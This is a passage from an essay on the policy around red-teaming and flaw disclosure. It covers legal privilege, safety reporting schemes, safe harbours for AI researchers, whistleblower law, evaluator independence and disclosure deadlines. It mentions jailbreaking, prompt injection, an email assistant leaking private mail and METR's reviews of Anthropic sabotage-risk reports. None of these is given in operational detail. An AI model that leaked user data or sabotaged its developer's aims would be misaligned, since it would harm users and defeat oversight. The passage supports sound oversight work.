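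*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines the consequences of legal privilege through 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022. Of the 23 lawyers asked whether they encouraged investigators to write a final report, none always did, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups".

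Many of the lawyers blamed a court decision from 2020. The bank Capital One had hired a law firm the day after discovering a breach that exposed the data of 100 million customers. Together they hired the security company Mandiant, which wrote a detailed report on what had gone wrong. The court ordered Capital One to give the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank had failed to show that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report without the prospect of a lawsuit. The judge also noted that Capital One had a contract with Mandiant before the breach and had circulated the report to technical and management staff. One lawyer told the researchers that about three-quarters of his cases had produced a written report before the ruling, and that at most a quarter did afterwards.

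Lawyers were particularly wary of written recommendations. If a report lists nine improvements and the company makes only three, a plaintiff can use the other six against it after the next attack. But the same list could help the company's IT staff argue for a bigger budget, or tell their successors what remained to be done. Investigators compared passing technical advice through lawyers to a game of "telephone". They also pointed out that companies with good security were more likely to get a written report, so the worst failures were the least documented.

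The lawyers had some reasonable arguments. Early theories about an attack often turn out to be wrong, and security firms sometimes pad their recommendations to sell more services. Schwarcz and colleagues suspect the lawyers also had a commercial motive, since law firms that specialise in cyberattacks get work by promising confidentiality, even though most attacks never lead to a lawsuit. They caution that interviews can't establish how common each practice is or exactly what causes it.

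The evidence is weaker for tests done before anything has gone wrong, which include most red-team exercises. Courts rarely treat these tests as confidential, because companies need them for ordinary business reasons. When customers sued the health insurer Premera Blue Cross over a 2015 breach, for example, the court refused to treat the company's technology audits from the previous two years as confidential. Some lawyers responded to this risk by softening the language of security assessments. One lawyer who received a report full of red warnings told the testers to leave it as a draft.

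Most interviewees nevertheless thought that the fear of lawsuits seldom stopped companies from testing. One lawyer reasoned that a company was unlikely to be attacked through a weakness an earlier assessment had identified, and that better security was worth the risk. In the model's terms, the expected blame was too small to outweigh the benefit. A few lawyers disagreed. The sample may also understate the problem, because the researchers did not interview companies' general counsels, who would be more likely than outside lawyers to know about tests a company had decided against.

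Unwritten findings can still be better than none. In the earlier example, the company faced blame of 6. If an oral report reduced the blame to 2 but also cut the chance of a successful repair to 70 per cent, the company would gain 0.3 × (0.7 × 10 − 3 − 2) − 0.5 = 0.1 by testing, so it would test after all. Leaving blame aside, testing would save 0.7 overall with an oral report and 1.6 with a written one. Removing the blame would therefore do more good than letting the company avoid it by leaving findings unwritten.

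### Can anyone punish ignorance?

The calculations suggest that a regulator should penalise a host for failing to look for weaknesses or failing to repair them, but not for discovering them. However, outsiders often can't observe either failure.

A company can't easily prove that it knows nothing. Polinsky and Shavell assume that even an independent auditor couldn't certify this, but that the state sometimes could, because it can demand documents and question people under oath. Judging by the interviews about cyberattacks, the assumption about the state seems optimistic, because a demand for documents achieves little if a lawyer has told everyone not to write any, and witnesses forget or change jobs.

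Regulators could instead require specific tests, but a company may pass those and remain ignorant of everything else. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but need not test them with a heavier one or check how long the brake cables last. Letting companies design the tests creates a different problem. In *Test Design*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz conclude from a theoretical model that sellers who choose what information to provide will probably favour simple pass-or-fail certificates. They argue that a public authority could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass.

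Repairs are hard to check too. To tell whether the email company's engineers had blocked more than the red team's exact wording, an outsider would need to know about the original attack and have permission to try variations on it.

The penalty in the model avoids much of this difficulty because it applies whenever an outsider finds the weakness first, regardless of what the company knew. If tests and repairs always worked, this would happen only when the company had failed to test or to repair. Real tests miss things, so some conscientious companies would be penalised too, but companies would still have an incentive to test. If a test caught the weakness only 80 per cent of the time, the company facing blame of 6 would still gain 0.3 × 0.8 × (10 + 3 − 3 − 6) − 0.5 = 0.46 by testing.

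A regulator could make this fairer by reducing the penalty for companies that can show what they tested and what they changed. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the evidence and can prove that it ran a test if it kept the records, even though it may be unable to prove its ignorance. The regulator could also be lenient towards companies that report their own weaknesses. It would still have to judge whether the tests were serious, because a company can easily choose a scope that avoids likely problems.

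The penalty is least effective when outsiders rarely discover weaknesses. If they had only a one-in-ten chance of finding this one, the fine would have to be 30, three times the harm, to produce an expected penalty of 3. A small company might be unable to pay that. A larger company might find it cheaper to obstruct outside researchers than to test its own product. Such penalties therefore need to come with some protection for people who look for weaknesses uninvited.

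Punishing concealment can also change how people interpret silence. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, modelled firms that risk a lawsuit if they hide bad news. In their model, this risk makes investors less suspicious of silence, so firms publish less good news. A stricter law may still be an efficient way to get information to investors, especially if disclosure would help competitors.

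Schwarcz and colleagues propose separating a company's analysis of an attack from the evidence that others use to hold the company responsible. Courts would keep the analysis out of lawsuits, even if the company shared it with insurers or regulators. In return, the company would have to disclose standard facts about the attack, and might have to preserve server logs and other raw evidence for plaintiffs. Schwarcz and colleagues would not protect tests done before an attack, because they found little sign that lawsuits deter such tests and feared that companies would use the protection to hide poor security. A regulator could still apply the idea of preserving evidence to red-teaming, by requiring hosts to keep a dated record of what the team was allowed to attack, what it tried and what the engineers changed afterwards.

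## Protecting those who find and report weaknesses

Some regulators and companies try to overcome the fear of blame by promising not to punish people for what they report. The conditions on that promise determine which weaknesses people can safely reveal.

### Reports the regulator never sees

The FAA can fine American pilots and suspend their licences. In April 1975 it began inviting them to report hazards voluntarily, but it decided that people would report more if the reports went to someone else. Since August 1975, NASA has collected and analysed the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA's circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the rules.

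Anyone can file a report, including controllers, mechanics and flight attendants. NASA employs retired controllers and mechanics, along with active and retired pilots, to read the reports. It bars its analysts from working for the FAA or an airline.

Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it doesn't, an analyst may contact the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the time and returns it without keeping a copy. It also deletes anything else that could identify the reporter or other people in the report. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA after removing these details. According to the FAA, the system has never had a breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

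The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them to penalise anyone. It also waives the penalty for some violations it hears about from another source. Suppose a pilot climbs above her assigned altitude by mistake and a controller tells the FAA. The agency can still investigate and record a violation, but she will pay no fine and keep her licence if the stamped strip shows that she reported the incident to NASA in time.

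To have a penalty waived, a pilot must send NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when she learned or should have learned of it. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found her in breach of its rules in the previous five years. The FAA can still record a violation when it waives the penalty, so she may not get a second waiver for some time. The waiver never covers crimes, accidents or conduct that shows she isn't competent to fly. NASA tells people not to send it reports of crimes or accidents, and forwards any it receives to the authorities with the names attached.

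The short deadline makes it risky for a pilot to wait and see whether anyone noticed. Because the scheme excludes accidents, it mostly collects information about things that nearly went wrong, which is also what a red team tries to provide.

It is less clear how much safer the system has made flying. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) quotes a 2004 review by Congress's auditors, which found that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme for measuring the system's overall effectiveness.

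### Who decides what was an honest mistake

Safety researchers use the term "just culture" for an organisation in which people can report honest errors without punishment but still have to answer for recklessness. A pilot who misreads an altitude has made an honest error, while a pilot who flies drunk is reckless because they knowingly take a serious risk without a good reason.

The psychologist James Reason helped popularise the idea in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). He argued that staff will report errors only if they know in advance where the organisation draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. To decide which side of the line an error falls on, he asked whether the person intended the harm, had been drinking or taking drugs, or knowingly broke a rule that they could reasonably have followed. He also asked whether an equally qualified colleague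 would probably have done the same in the same situation. If a colleague would have, punishing the person is unlikely to prevent the next error. Reason also recommended separating the people who collect reports from those who can discipline staff, as NASA's system does.

Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, is more sceptical of such tests. In *Just Culture* (2007), he argues that words such as "reckless" always need interpretation, and that the same decision looks worse to people who know it ended badly. He thinks the important question is who decides what conduct is acceptable. In his view, an organisation should settle that before anything goes wrong, involve people who understand the work, and decide how far to protect safety reports from the courts.

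Reason's questions make decisions more consistent, but Dekker identifies a problem they can't solve, which is who gets to decide. NASA keeps the reports, but the FAA decides whether a violation was inadvertent and also brings the case against the pilot. The pilots' association AOPA devoted an article, *NASA's potentially complicating caveat*, to that condition alone. Airlines can run a separate reporting programme with the FAA and usually a third party, such as the employees' union. Together they respond to reports with corrective action instead of punishment.

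The same question arises in red-teaming. Suppose a tester opens real customers' mail after agreeing not to. She may have mistaken a customer's account for a test account, or she may have wanted a more dramatic finding. Reason's method is to ask whether another competent tester could easily have made the same mistake. But if the manager of the email product answers that question, he has an interest in finding her reckless, because that would help him discredit her report.

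### Smaller fines for companies that report themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers companies a similar bargain. Under its audit policy, introduced in 1995, a company can avoid much of the fine for breaking environmental law if it finds, reports and corrects the violation itself. EPA says its fines generally have two parts, one for the seriousness of the violation and one to recover the money the company saved by breaking the law. A company that meets all nine conditions of the policy doesn't have to pay the part for seriousness.

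The company must report the violation within 21 days of discovering it, normally correct it within 60, take steps to prevent a repeat and cooperate with the agency. It must also have found the violation voluntarily, not through legally required monitoring, and before a regulator was likely to find it. Repeat violations don't qualify, nor do breaches of an earlier order or settlement, or violations that caused serious harm or an imminent threat of it. Finally, the company must have found the problem through systematic checks. If it meets every other condition but this one, it can still have the first part of the fine cut by 75 per cent, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses*.

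The policy reduces the blame that follows a finding, but the company still has to pay for the repair. Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003.

Toffel and Short investigated whether these facilities later behaved better. They matched each self-reporting facility regulated under the Clean Air Act with others in the same industry that had the same number of inspections and violations, and the same record of enforcement action, in each of the two previous years. The sample contained 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had reported themselves. They then compared how the two groups changed over the next five years, using accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks, as their main measure of performance.

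Accidental releases fell by 20 per cent at the self-reporting facilities relative to the others, or by about 0.35 a year at sites that had previously averaged 1.7. Regulators also inspected the self-reporters 17 per cent less often, although EPA had never promised them fewer inspections. One EPA inspector told the researchers that a voluntary report made her less suspicious of a facility, but another said it made him more suspicious.

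The benefits were concentrated among facilities with clean records. Self-reporters with no recent violations had 23 per cent fewer releases than similar sites that hadn't reported themselves. Among facilities with recent violations, the difference was 7 per cent, which could easily have been due to chance. The gap between the two results was only marginally significant (p = 0.06), so the study is better evidence that self-reporting worked at sites with clean records than that it failed elsewhere. The abstract of the 2011 published version reports improvements among self-reporters without drawing this distinction.

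The study can't prove that the policy caused the improvement. Companies chose whether to report themselves, and those that did may already have been planning to spend more on safety. The facilities also supplied the figures on accidental releases, so the count depended partly on how carefully they kept records. But more careful record-keeping would probably have raised the number of recorded releases, which makes the fall more convincing.

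Companies seem to have used the policy mainly for minor violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big field, small potatoes*, found that self-reported violations were more likely to involve paperwork, and less likely to involve emissions, than those that regulators detected. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that used the policy with 551 that regulators had caught, and found a similar pattern. This may be partly because the policy excludes violations that caused serious harm. But the pattern also suggests that a regulator who offered AI companies leniency for reporting their own weaknesses could receive many reports without learning about the worst problems.

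### What AI companies promise outside researchers

In early 2024, people who tested AI models without an invitation had little protection. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) examined the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. The leading companies' terms of service banned much of what safety researchers do, including jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own safety rules). Several companies had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

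Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work. Other researchers chose safer topics or shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. This evidence came from informal conversations with people who had gone ahead with their research, so it can't show how many others gave up.

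The paper called on AI companies to make two promises to researchers who followed their rules for testing and disclosure. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would agree not to sue these researchers. Under a technical safe harbour, they would agree not to suspend the researchers' accounts, and would offer an appeal if they did so by mistake. Companies would no longer be the only ones to decide whether someone had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after reading a draft.

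*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a 2025 follow-up proposal by 34 authors. Under the proposal, a company should take legal action against a researcher only if it has evidence that the researcher broke its rules. The proposal also called for governments to favour buying AI systems that outsiders had tested, according to Johnson, policy director of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University. That would give companies a commercial reason to allow such testing.

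In 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for people who report security flaws, turned protection for good-faith AI research into a standard commitment that companies can adopt. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, a company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over such research, to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service and to support researchers if someone else sues them over authorised work.

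The commitment applies only to systems that the company owns or controls. If the email assistant runs on another company's model, the email company can't promise that the model's developer will leave the researcher's account alone. No company can promise that prosecutors won't bring charges, either. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would not charge people under the main American hacking law for good-faith security research. But HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*).

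Researchers also need to know which findings a company will accept. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025; USENIX Security 2026) looked for disclosure policies at 264 companies that sell AI products. It found no way to report a flaw at 36 per cent of the companies, and only 18 per cent had a policy that mentioned AI. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67 per cent included some form of safe harbour, compared with 18 per cent of the others.

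The policies accepted some kinds of AI weakness much more often than others. The table shows how often they listed each of six kinds as eligible or excluded.

| Weakness | Eligible | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying or extracting the model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up answers) | 1 | 6 |

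The numbers are small because few policies went into this much detail. Still, someone who reported the flaw in the email assistant would have a good chance of having the report considered, because the flaw exposes private data, while someone who reported getting the same assistant to encourage self-harm might not. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI similarly argued that problems with a model's behaviour are rarely separate bugs it can fix directly.

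These are reasonable grounds for not paying a reward, but weaker ones for withholding legal protection. A safe harbour normally requires researchers to stay within the company's rules, so someone who investigates an excluded weakness may get neither a reward nor legal protection. Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of publicly reported AI incidents involving the companies they studied, yet only about 5 per cent of companies accepted reports of such problems. The incident figures rely heavily on news coverage, which probably exaggerates the share of misinformation. Companies may also be more flexible than their policies suggest. The coding company Cursor, for example, has fixed prompt-injection flaws even though its policy doesn't mention AI.

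### One report for several companies

A researcher with full legal protection may still not know where to send a finding. The 2025 proposal included a standard flaw report, with instructions for reproducing the problem and figures on how often it occurs. A central organisation would pass each report to every affected company and publish it after a delay. This system could have warned Google about the training-data flaw described earlier.

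Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built FLARE-AI, a tool for reporting flaws, after consulting 49 experts and comparing 12 existing reporting systems. Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously. The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53, because people are more likely to complete a short form but engineers need details to reproduce a flaw. FLARE-AI requires six fields and shows others only when they are relevant. It allows anonymous reports, and users can also download a finished report and send it themselves.

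An AI flaw-reporting tool launched in July 2026 can hide a researcher's identity and save hours of form-filling, but it doesn't protect the researcher from a lawsuit or a suspended account. At launch, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) described it in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

### What employees can report

An internal red-teamer has usually signed a confidentiality agreement, and a safe harbour for outside researchers doesn't release her from it. Whether she can report a finding outside the organisation depends mainly on whistleblower law.

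California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. At companies that train the largest AI models, it protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which includes many internal red-teamers. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager or a colleague in a similar role who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. The largest of these companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

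The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. To count as catastrophic under the Act, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage, and it must happen through one of several listed routes, such as help with making a biological weapon. A leak of private email would almost never qualify. California's general whistleblower law might still protect the tester if she reasonably believed that the leak broke a privacy law and reported it to a government agency.

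SB 53 does not protect contractors, who do much of the industry's red-teaming, or anyone who takes a finding to a journalist. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. They can report to a public authority without telling the company first. They can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger to the public is imminent.

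However, the directive protects people who report breaches of the law, and a model can have a serious weakness without its developer having broken any. Similarly, American trade-secret law lets people disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A red-teamer who thinks a lawful product is dangerous may therefore have no protected way to tell anyone outside the company, unless the danger is great enough for SB 53 to apply.

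### When the finding itself is a crime

All these schemes face the objection that people could escape the consequences of bad conduct by reporting it. The usual reply is that immunity covers the report, not the conduct. The FAA can't use a pilot's report against her, but it can investigate the same flight using evidence from other sources. Similarly, reporting how he got into a mailbox doesn't give a researcher permission to sell what he found there.

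The reply is broadly right, but the schemes are less strict than it implies. The FAA and EPA also waive some penalties for the conduct itself, which is why they exclude the most serious cases. A safe harbour has to cover some conduct too, because the company could otherwise ignore the report and sue the researcher over the test. It protects testing that the rules allow and leaves the researcher responsible for anything beyond that.

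This separation fails when a researcher can't demonstrate a weakness without committing a crime. Suppose a researcher suspects that an image generator will produce sexual images of children. The most direct test is to prompt it for one. If it produces the image, he has created material that is illegal to make or possess. He can't report how he found the flaw without admitting what he did, and attaching the image as evidence would mean distributing it.

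A company's safe harbour is little help here because, as Longpre and colleagues pointed out in 2024, it can protect researchers from a civil lawsuit but not from criminal charges. Only one of the 12 reporting systems in the FLARE-AI survey gave any guidance on such material. FLARE-AI's first step includes a question about it and directs people to the authorities instead of accepting the images. That stops the tool from spreading them, but it doesn't protect a researcher who has already made one.

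A researcher could legally test related behaviour, such as whether the model refuses to make sexual images of adults, but this would be weaker evidence. Longpre and colleagues recommended that governments issue clear guidance on testing for illegal content and, where appropriate, create a safe harbour against prosecution, which might need a new statute. Such a law would probably have to name or license the people it protects, because an exemption for anyone who claimed to be testing a model would give people who collect illegal images an excuse.

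## Who controls an outside tester's report and when it appears

Outside testers who work by agreement with a company face less legal risk from it than uninvited researchers do. But the company has some influence over their report, because it usually chooses the testers, may pay them, and negotiates what they can publish.

### When factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on what happens when a company chooses and pays its own auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Those in heavily polluting industries had to send the state regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported illegal pollution could expect to lose a client.

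Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative in a two-year randomised trial of 473 plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They left 240 plants under the existing system. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

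Auditors under the existing system reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit on particles in chimney smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the rules. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

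Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. They had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the regulator could close them.

The researchers tested all the changes together, so the trial can't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements mattered most. An AI company that copied only one change might get much less benefit.

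Other conditions in Gujarat would be hard to reproduce in AI red-teaming. Emissions have a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, so a second engineer can show that the first was wrong, but two competent AI red teams can find different weaknesses without either being dishonest. Gujarat also had enough qualified auditors to assign them at random, while few organisations can test the most advanced AI models. The plants had to accept an audit, whereas most AI evaluations are voluntary, so a company that disliked its assigned evaluator could refuse the test.

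Some governments are starting to require outside checks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large AI developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. If developers choose and pay these auditors, they will be in much the same position as Gujarat's factories before the trial. The trial is a good reason to have someone else check a sample of AI evaluators' work, though it doesn't show that they falsify results.

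### Paying for an AI evaluation

Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators despite doubts about the evaluators' independence. Evaluators have responded by setting rules for themselves. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money from others. It discloses the funding in each public report and never lets payment depend on the results.

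The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside testing organisations, published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. In September 2026 it also published an open letter about "embedded" evaluators, who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. More than 200 people have signed the letter, according to the *Governance* page of Transluce, an evaluator that founded and chairs the forum.

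Under the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an AI company should not own or govern its evaluator, give it other significant business, or reward it for particular findings. The letter also calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that an evaluator who obeys AEF-1 can still soften a report to get invited back by the company. He illustrates this with an invented evaluator who receives a lucrative job offer from the company being assessed. He also argues that AEF-1 overlooks recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. His example shows a gap in the rules but doesn't show that anyone has exploited it.

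Better evidence comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator that assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it depends on good relationships with companies and that this made it less inclined to object to redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and its frankness makes them more credible, but readers can't judge the claims it left out.

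Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, with the first money coming through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. This would make evaluators less dependent on any one company's money, as the central fund did in Gujarat, but they would still depend on each company for access.

Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between assessments, or making them wait before they take a job with a company they have assessed or one of its competitors. Auditors and bank supervisors already follow such rules. The rules are harder to apply in AI because few people have the expertise, so Charnock and colleagues put more weight on disclosing and managing conflicts of interest.

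### Four levels of disclosure

Even an independent evaluator can publish only what the agreement with the company allows. Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of public disclosure.

| What the evaluator publishes | What the public learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, not even that an assessment took place | No public pressure to repair weaknesses |
| A statement | The company, purpose and dates | People may assume that the company passed |
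| A summary report | Scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations | Readers can't examine the evidence |
| A detailed report | The contents of a summary, plus methods, evidence and unresolved questions | More work and a greater risk of revealing something sensitive |

A summary of the email assistant's tests might say that the assistant sometimes disclosed private mail. A detailed report could add that this happened in 14 of 50 attempts, and that the company had not let the team test attachments.

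When evaluators have continuous access, Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every three months. Companies change their internal systems quickly, so an older report may describe safeguards that no longer exist. The reports would also list any recommendations the company had not yet addressed.

### The terms that decide what appears

Suppose the email company hires an outside team, which finds the flaw. The contract will almost certainly include a confidentiality clause, because the testers will see customers' data and the company's code. If the clause covers everything they learn, they will need permission to publish anything. The AI Evaluator Forum therefore wants companies to limit such clauses so that evaluators can describe their methods, their findings and the terms they worked under. It also wants evaluators to be able to speak directly to the company's board.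 Charnock and colleagues would add a safe harbour for testing within the agreed scope.

Most agreements let the company see the report before publication, which is useful because the company may notice a factual error or a detail that would help an attacker. METR sent its draft to the four companies a week before the planned date to notify them, not to ask for approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments. A review can also lead to a more thorough investigation. When METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the company allowed two extra visits so that the groups could fix limitations in their earlier drafts, which increased their time on site from two days to six.

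A review needs a time limit, however, because without one the email company could promise not to suppress the report and then delay it for a year while checking it.

The right to redact can be broad or narrow. In the incident investigation, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms. Charnock and colleagues want a narrower right that protects sensitive information but does not let a company remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a similar limit. He would let companies redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party.

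The exception for commercially sensitive material could defeat the purpose of the limit, since almost any serious weakness could cost a company customers. The AI Evaluator Forum's narrower list would allow redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. A company could still argue over what counts as intellectual property, but it couldn't remove a finding just because competitors might use it in their advertising.

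Readers can't tell how much a redaction matters, because they can't see what was removed. SecureBio and Charnock et al. therefore want the evaluator to say whether the redactions affect the conclusions. If the email company removed the figure of 14 in 50, the testers could at least say that important evidence about how often the leak occurred was missing.

A company with the right to stop publication does not need to argue about redactions. The companies in METR's pilot did not have to approve the final report, but each could withdraw silently, for any reason, before agreeing to the use of its non-public information. Four companies stayed, and readers would not have learned if a fifth had withdrawn.

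Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a company block the findings but not the announcement that an assessment had taken place. Customers could then tell a company that had withheld its results from one that had never tested. In the earlier example of ten companies, the two with the worst results could keep quiet because customers couldn't make that distinction.

If every test is public knowledge, customers will know that these two companies are withholding results and will think worse of them. In practice, customers could conclude less from a missing report, because a company might block one to protect a genuine trade secret. Still, an announced test with no published findings would at least prompt questions.

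Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an exit clause may persuade more companies to take part, but they don't recommend one. They call for guarantees that companies can't block evaluators' findings. As long as assessments are voluntary, though, some companies may refuse those terms.

Evaluators make mistakes, so an agreement should also cover corrections. SecureBio publicly corrects its reports when it finds an error or changes its mind. Where disclosure is appropriate, it also publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, so that the company can't quote a favourable result out of context. If the two sides disagree about a fact, the evaluator can publish both versions, which is safer than letting the company rewrite the finding.

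### An outside opinion on the redactions

Anthropic has let METR read the unredacted versions of some of its risk reports and comment publicly on the redactions. The first, in 2025, covered the risk that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the redactions by four criteria: what kind of information Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the cuts reasonably balanced the company's interests with the public's, and whether any missing passage was material to METR's disagreements with the report.

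METR found the redactions relatively small and mostly technical, and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one in the text. It asked Anthropic to summarise some of the missing information about how the models differed, because this was important to METR's conclusions. The final report then described the kind of evidence METR had seen, without giving the figures.

METR used the same criteria in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers five redactions in a report on a later model. Anthropic had justified four of them as protecting intellectual property. One of those four contained no intellectual property, though METR agreed that it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had justified the fifth on public safety grounds, and METR thought the stated reason should also have mentioned the company's operational security. METR broadly accepted all five redactions,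 but thought part of one passage could have been published with little harm to Anthropic.

These disagreements are minor, and METR said the redacted information had little influence on its conclusions. But the distinction between intellectual property and commercial sensitivity matters in practice, because under the AI Evaluator Forum's list, Anthropic might have had to publish the passage that was only commercially sensitive.

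A review of redactions can't reveal what a company never put in the report. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR privately, and METR did not assess whether the answers belonged in the report. Some answers led METR to drop or downgrade a criticism, so readers have to trust its judgement on those points. METR published separate reviews of the February and March versions of the report, which lets readers see how its assessment changed. It recommended the review of the version it first received (METR, 2026).

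### Why researchers set deadlines

Uninvited researchers have usually signed no agreement with the company, so they can decide when to publish. If they publish immediately, attackers may learn about the weakness before anyone can fix it. If they wait indefinitely, customers remain exposed to anyone else who finds it, and the company has little reason to hurry. Coordinated disclosure with a deadline is a compromise between these risks.

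In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) model a software company that typically releases a patch later than would be best for society, because its customers bear part of the harm from the delay. A body that coordinates disclosure can speed up the patch by waiting less time before it publishes the vulnerability, and a longer wait does not always produce a better patch.

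Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the technical details. If a company releases a fix within that time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it. The deadline is seven days for flaws that attackers are already using. In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, the company and product concerned and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details.

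There is some evidence that publicly disclosing software flaws speeds up repairs. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues used records from two organisations that track software flaws, including the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. They estimated that disclosure made a company that had not yet released a repair nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment.

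Suppose a company has a 1 per cent chance each day of releasing a fix. After about 69 days, there is an even chance that it has released one. If disclosure raises the daily chance to 2.5 per cent, it takes about 28 days to reach the same point.

The estimate comes from observed cases, not an experiment, and the flaws researchers disclose sooner may also be easier to repair. The estimate measures how quickly companies respond, not how many customers attackers harm in the meantime. It supports setting a deadline but doesn't show that 90 days is better than 60 or 120.

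### Weaknesses without a final repair

A deadline works best when the company can finish the repair and no one else has to make it. In AI, neither condition holds reliably. Sinha and colleagues point out that computer security has a few similar cases, such as Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors that has no general repair. Companies responded by blocking particular attacks where they could and adding more layers of defence.

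The disclosure of Spectre shows how hard it can be to time a report. Google researchers told chipmakers about it in June 2017, and the companies involved agreed to publish in January 2018, long after the usual 90 days. So many companies were preparing defences that the news leaked, and they had to publish several days early.

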